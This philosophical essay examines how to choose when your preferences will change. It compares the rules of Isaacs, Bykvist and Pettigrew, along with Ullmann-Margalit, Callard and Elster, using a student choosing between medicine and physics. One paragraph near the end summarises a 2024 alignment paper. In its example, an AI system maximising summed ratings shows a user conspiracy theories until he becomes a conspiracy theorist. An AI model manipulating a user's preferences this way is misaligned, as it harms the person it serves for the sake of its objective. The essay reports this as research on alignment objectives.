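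*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* tests this view with three examples:

- You love Disney's water parks, and there is a 20-year waiting list for the best one. Joining costs £100. You know that in 20 years such parks will bore you.
- You expect your views on immigration to become illiberal over the next 20 years, and you can now choose the policy that your country will have then.
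- You have a new friend whom you will value more and more. You can accept a dream job that starts in 20 years, but taking it would end the friendship. You now prefer to take the job when it comes, but by then you will prefer to keep the friend.

In the first example, paying seems foolish. In the second, you should choose the liberal policy, because you now think your later opinion will be wrong. In the third, both sets of preferences seem to matter, and so does how long you will hold each one.

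A defender of present preferences can explain the first example. Most people who like water parks want to visit them *because* they enjoy them, so they already prefer not to buy a holiday that will bore them. The third example is harder to explain this way. If you fully understand how much the friendship will come to mean to you and still prefer the job, then under Isaacs's rule you should take it, no matter how strongly you will object for the rest of your life.

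The post proposes dividing utility into three parts. Moral judgements count only as you make them now. Values such as friendship, which you can hold whether or not you are with your friend at the time, count at every moment from now on. Pleasures count only at the moment you have them. If *t* is the present and *tᵢ* runs over all times from now on, the utility of an outcome is

U = O(t) + Σ E(tᵢ) + Σ M(tᵢ)

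where O is its moral value, E its enduring personal value and M its momentary value.

This fits the three examples, but a career may have value of all three kinds. The student may come to enjoy her days on the ward, to see medicine as part of who she is, and to believe that talented people have a duty to heal the sick. Her later self might also classify these differently, and regard something she now considers a taste as a moral duty. She would then have to decide whose classification to use.

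Another answer is that only later preferences should count, since the later self has to live with the result. But the student's later preferences depend on her choice. As a doctor she would prefer medicine, and as a physicist she would prefer physics by 6 to 5, so this rule supports whichever career she picks.

It can also count against every option. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist considers someone who will prefer to be single if he marries and prefer to be married if he stays single. Bykvist holds that what is prudent for a person depends only on how he would feel about each life while leading it. If he would value marriage at 4 while married and single life at 3 while single, he should marry, even though he would then envy his single friends. By the same reasoning, the student should study medicine, because 9 is more than 6.

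Bykvist's proposal gives one answer where the simpler rule gives none or two. Its weakness is that it seems to favour any life that produces enough enthusiasm. Suppose a treatment would make the student value a lifetime of sorting buttons at 20. The proposal compares only how she would value each life while living it, so it implies that she should take the treatment. Most people would want their present horror at the idea to count too.

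### A weighted sum of selves

After spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child, Pettigrew wrote a book on the problem of changing values. He explains its main idea in *Choosing for changing selves I*. He treats himself as a collective of past, present and future selves that hold different values. The person choosing has to combine those values, as a committee might combine the views of its members.

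In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew argues that a person should use her current probabilities together with a weighted average of the utilities of all these selves. If *uᵢ* is the utility function of one self and *βᵢ* its weight, the value of an outcome *x* is

U(x) = Σ βᵢ · uᵢ(x), where the weights add up to 1

Suppose the student counts only her present self, with weight *w*, and the later self she would have in each career, with weight 1 − *w*. Then

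- Medicine: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w
- Physics: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

She should study medicine if *w*, the weight she gives her present self, is below 0.75. At a weight of 0.8, medicine is worth 5.8 and she should study physics. If she weights her two selves equally, medicine is worth 7. Isaacs's rule corresponds to a weight of 1, and Bykvist's comparison to a weight of 0.

Counting past selves can change the answer too. Suppose that at fifteen the student longed to be a doctor and would have valued medicine at 8 and physics at 4. If the past self gets a weight of 0.1, the present self 0.7 and the later self 0.2, medicine is worth 0.8 + 3.5 + 1.8 = 6.1 and physics 0.4 + 4.2 + 1.2 = 5.8. Pettigrew counts past selves because a person benefits from the sacrifices those selves made. If the student gave up her evenings at fifteen to study for medical school, she may owe her past self something. But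 it is hard to see why a wish she has abandoned should count if she made no sacrifice for it.

The answer depends on the weights given to different selves, and Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict limits on them. He suggests that a self should count for more if it is more closely connected to the present self through shared memories, beliefs and values. This would let a left-wing voter give little weight to the right-wing views she expects to hold in old age.

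However, Pettigrew sees a danger in giving more weight to selves whose values are closer to our current ones. If a person decides not to adopt a child only because becoming a parent would make her values very different, she may be showing an unattractive chauvinism about the values she happens to have. The more medicine would change the student, the less her later approval would count, so she might avoid the changes she would have been most grateful for.

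The result can also depend on how finely the student describes the outcomes. Suppose her later self would value working in the city at 10 and on the coast at 4. She now thinks these equally likely, but as a doctor she will be 90% sure of getting the city. If she uses her later self's utility for "a medical career", she gets 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If she takes the later utilities for city and coast separately and applies her current probabilities, she gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. To avoid this, Pettigrew proposes combining utilities only for states that specify everything any of her selves cares about. This keeps the later self's beliefs out of the sum, but it requires the student to know what all her selves would care about.

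### Putting two selves on one scale

The weighted sum also assumes that 9 means the same for the later self as it would for the present one. But each utility function has an arbitrary zero and unit, so doubling all the later self's utilities changes the sum without changing her preferences:

- Medicine: 5w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 13w
- Physics: 6w + 12(1 − w) = 12 − 6w

Medicine is now the better choice if *w* is below 6/7, or about 0.86. If the student gives her present self a weight of 0.8, changing the scale changes what she should study from physics to medicine.

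The zero point of each self's utility scale also matters. The doctor and the physicist are different later selves, and the sum for each career includes only one of them. If we add 3 to all the physicist's utilities, her preferences stay the same, but physics is now worth 6w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 3w, which is more than medicine's 9 − 4w for any w above 0. So the student has to be able to compare how well off the different selves are, as well as how strongly they prefer one thing to another.

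She could fix the scale with two outcomes, as in the averaging test, but only if all her selves would feel the same way about each one. She could instead set each self's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, but then a self who cared intensely about her career would count no more than one who barely cared about anything.

Isaacs points out that Pettigrew's answer to the first problem also depends on such comparisons. When one doctor values her work at 9 and another at 2, the student can average the figures only if both doctors use the same scale. In ordinary life, we can often tell that one friend minds something more than another does. Rough comparisons like this may be enough when one option is far ahead, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a threshold of 0.75 from one of 0.86.

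Isaacs's rule avoids the problem because it uses only one utility function. This is an advantage, though the student may feel that she can make some comparison between how much she now prefers physics and how much she would come to love medicine.

### Second-order preferences and aspiration

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed these choices in her 2006 paper "Big Decisions". She defines a big decision as one that changes the person who makes it and cannot be undone. The person knows this when she decides, and afterward she keeps thinking about the option she rejected. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that people can make such decisions on rational grounds, because the old self and the new self judge by different standards.

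She described a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. Eventually he had a child, became as boring as the others, and was happy. She thought making sense of this story requires second-order preferences, or preferences about which preferences to have. Before the birth, the man preferred not to have the preferences of a boring parent.

Second-order preferences help when they stay the same. A heroin user who wants to stop wanting heroin, and who will still be glad to have stopped afterwards, has a good reason to seek treatment. But the boring father came to approve of his new preferences, so his second-order preferences changed too. Pettigrew makes the same point about a person who values friends above family and approves of doing so, but who will probably reverse both judgements after adopting a child. Third-order preferences might settle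 the conflict, but those can also change.

Ullmann-Margalit also observed that people often drift into a new life by small steps without making a big decision. The student might take a summer job in a hospital, then a course in anatomy, then a place at medical school. She could stop at each stage, but the earlier steps would already have changed the preferences she uses to decide whether to stop.

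In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives a more hopeful account of gradual change. She objects to treating the change as the result of a single decision, because people often work for years to acquire a value they only partly understand at the start. A student in a music appreciation class may find symphonies dull and promise herself chocolate for staying awake. But she can tell that her present reasons for listening are inadequate, and she is trying to acquire better ones. Callard calls such a student's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value she does not yet fully grasp.

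If the student were already drawn to medicine in this way, she would have a reason to begin training that her current figure of 5 leaves out. She could also test the attraction, since she would learn a little more about what doctors value with each month on the ward. Callard's account plausibly describes many parents and musicians. It is less useful to a student who predicts that she would come to love medicine but has no wish to become someone who does. She would also have to judge for herself which values are worth aspiring to, since people have worked hard to acquire bad ones.

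### Preferences that adapt to the result

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) models "adaptive preferences" on the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. People form these preferences unintentionally, because of what is available to them. If medical schools reject the student and she then comes to value physics at 9, it would be odd to conclude that the rejection benefited her. That conclusion follows from any theory that takes later preferences at face value, and such a theory could also justify a society that taught poor people to want very little.

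The same worry applies to free choices. In a reply to Paul's talk, Crockett pointed to psychological evidence that people come to prefer what they have chosen. If doctors would have become just as fond of physics had they studied it instead, their enthusiasm for medicine is poor evidence that it is the better choice.

Other people may also cause the change. Public officials sometimes "nudge" people, steering them towards an option without forbidding the others, and one test of a nudge is whether the people it affects approve of it by their own standards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew explains that Paul and Cass Sunstein raised the concern that a nudge may pass this test only because it has changed those standards.

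Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask the same question about AI systems that can influence the preferences they serve. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who rates it at +100 each time. A system that adds up his ratings as they occur will convert him if it has at least three steps. A system that judges everything by his initial preferences will leave him alone, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two, and find faults in all of them. One of their own proposals allows only actions that Bob would rank at least as high as doing nothing, whichever of his possible preferences he came to have. In this example, the system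 could only do nothing.

Elster did not want to dismiss every preference that changes with circumstances, because people also learn from experience. He suggested that we can often distinguish adaptive preferences from learned ones by whether they reverse when the circumstances change back. If the fox finds a ladder and wants the grapes again, its contempt for them was adaptive. Someone who has lived in both the city and the country, and who prefers the country wherever she is living, has probably learned something about both.

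The test is imperfect, since an adaptation can become permanent if it lasts long enough. The student also can't apply it to herself in time, because she has to choose before her preferences change. But she can apply it to the people she asks for advice. The testimony of a doctor who left medicine for research and then came back is better evidence than that of a doctor who never had the chance to leave.
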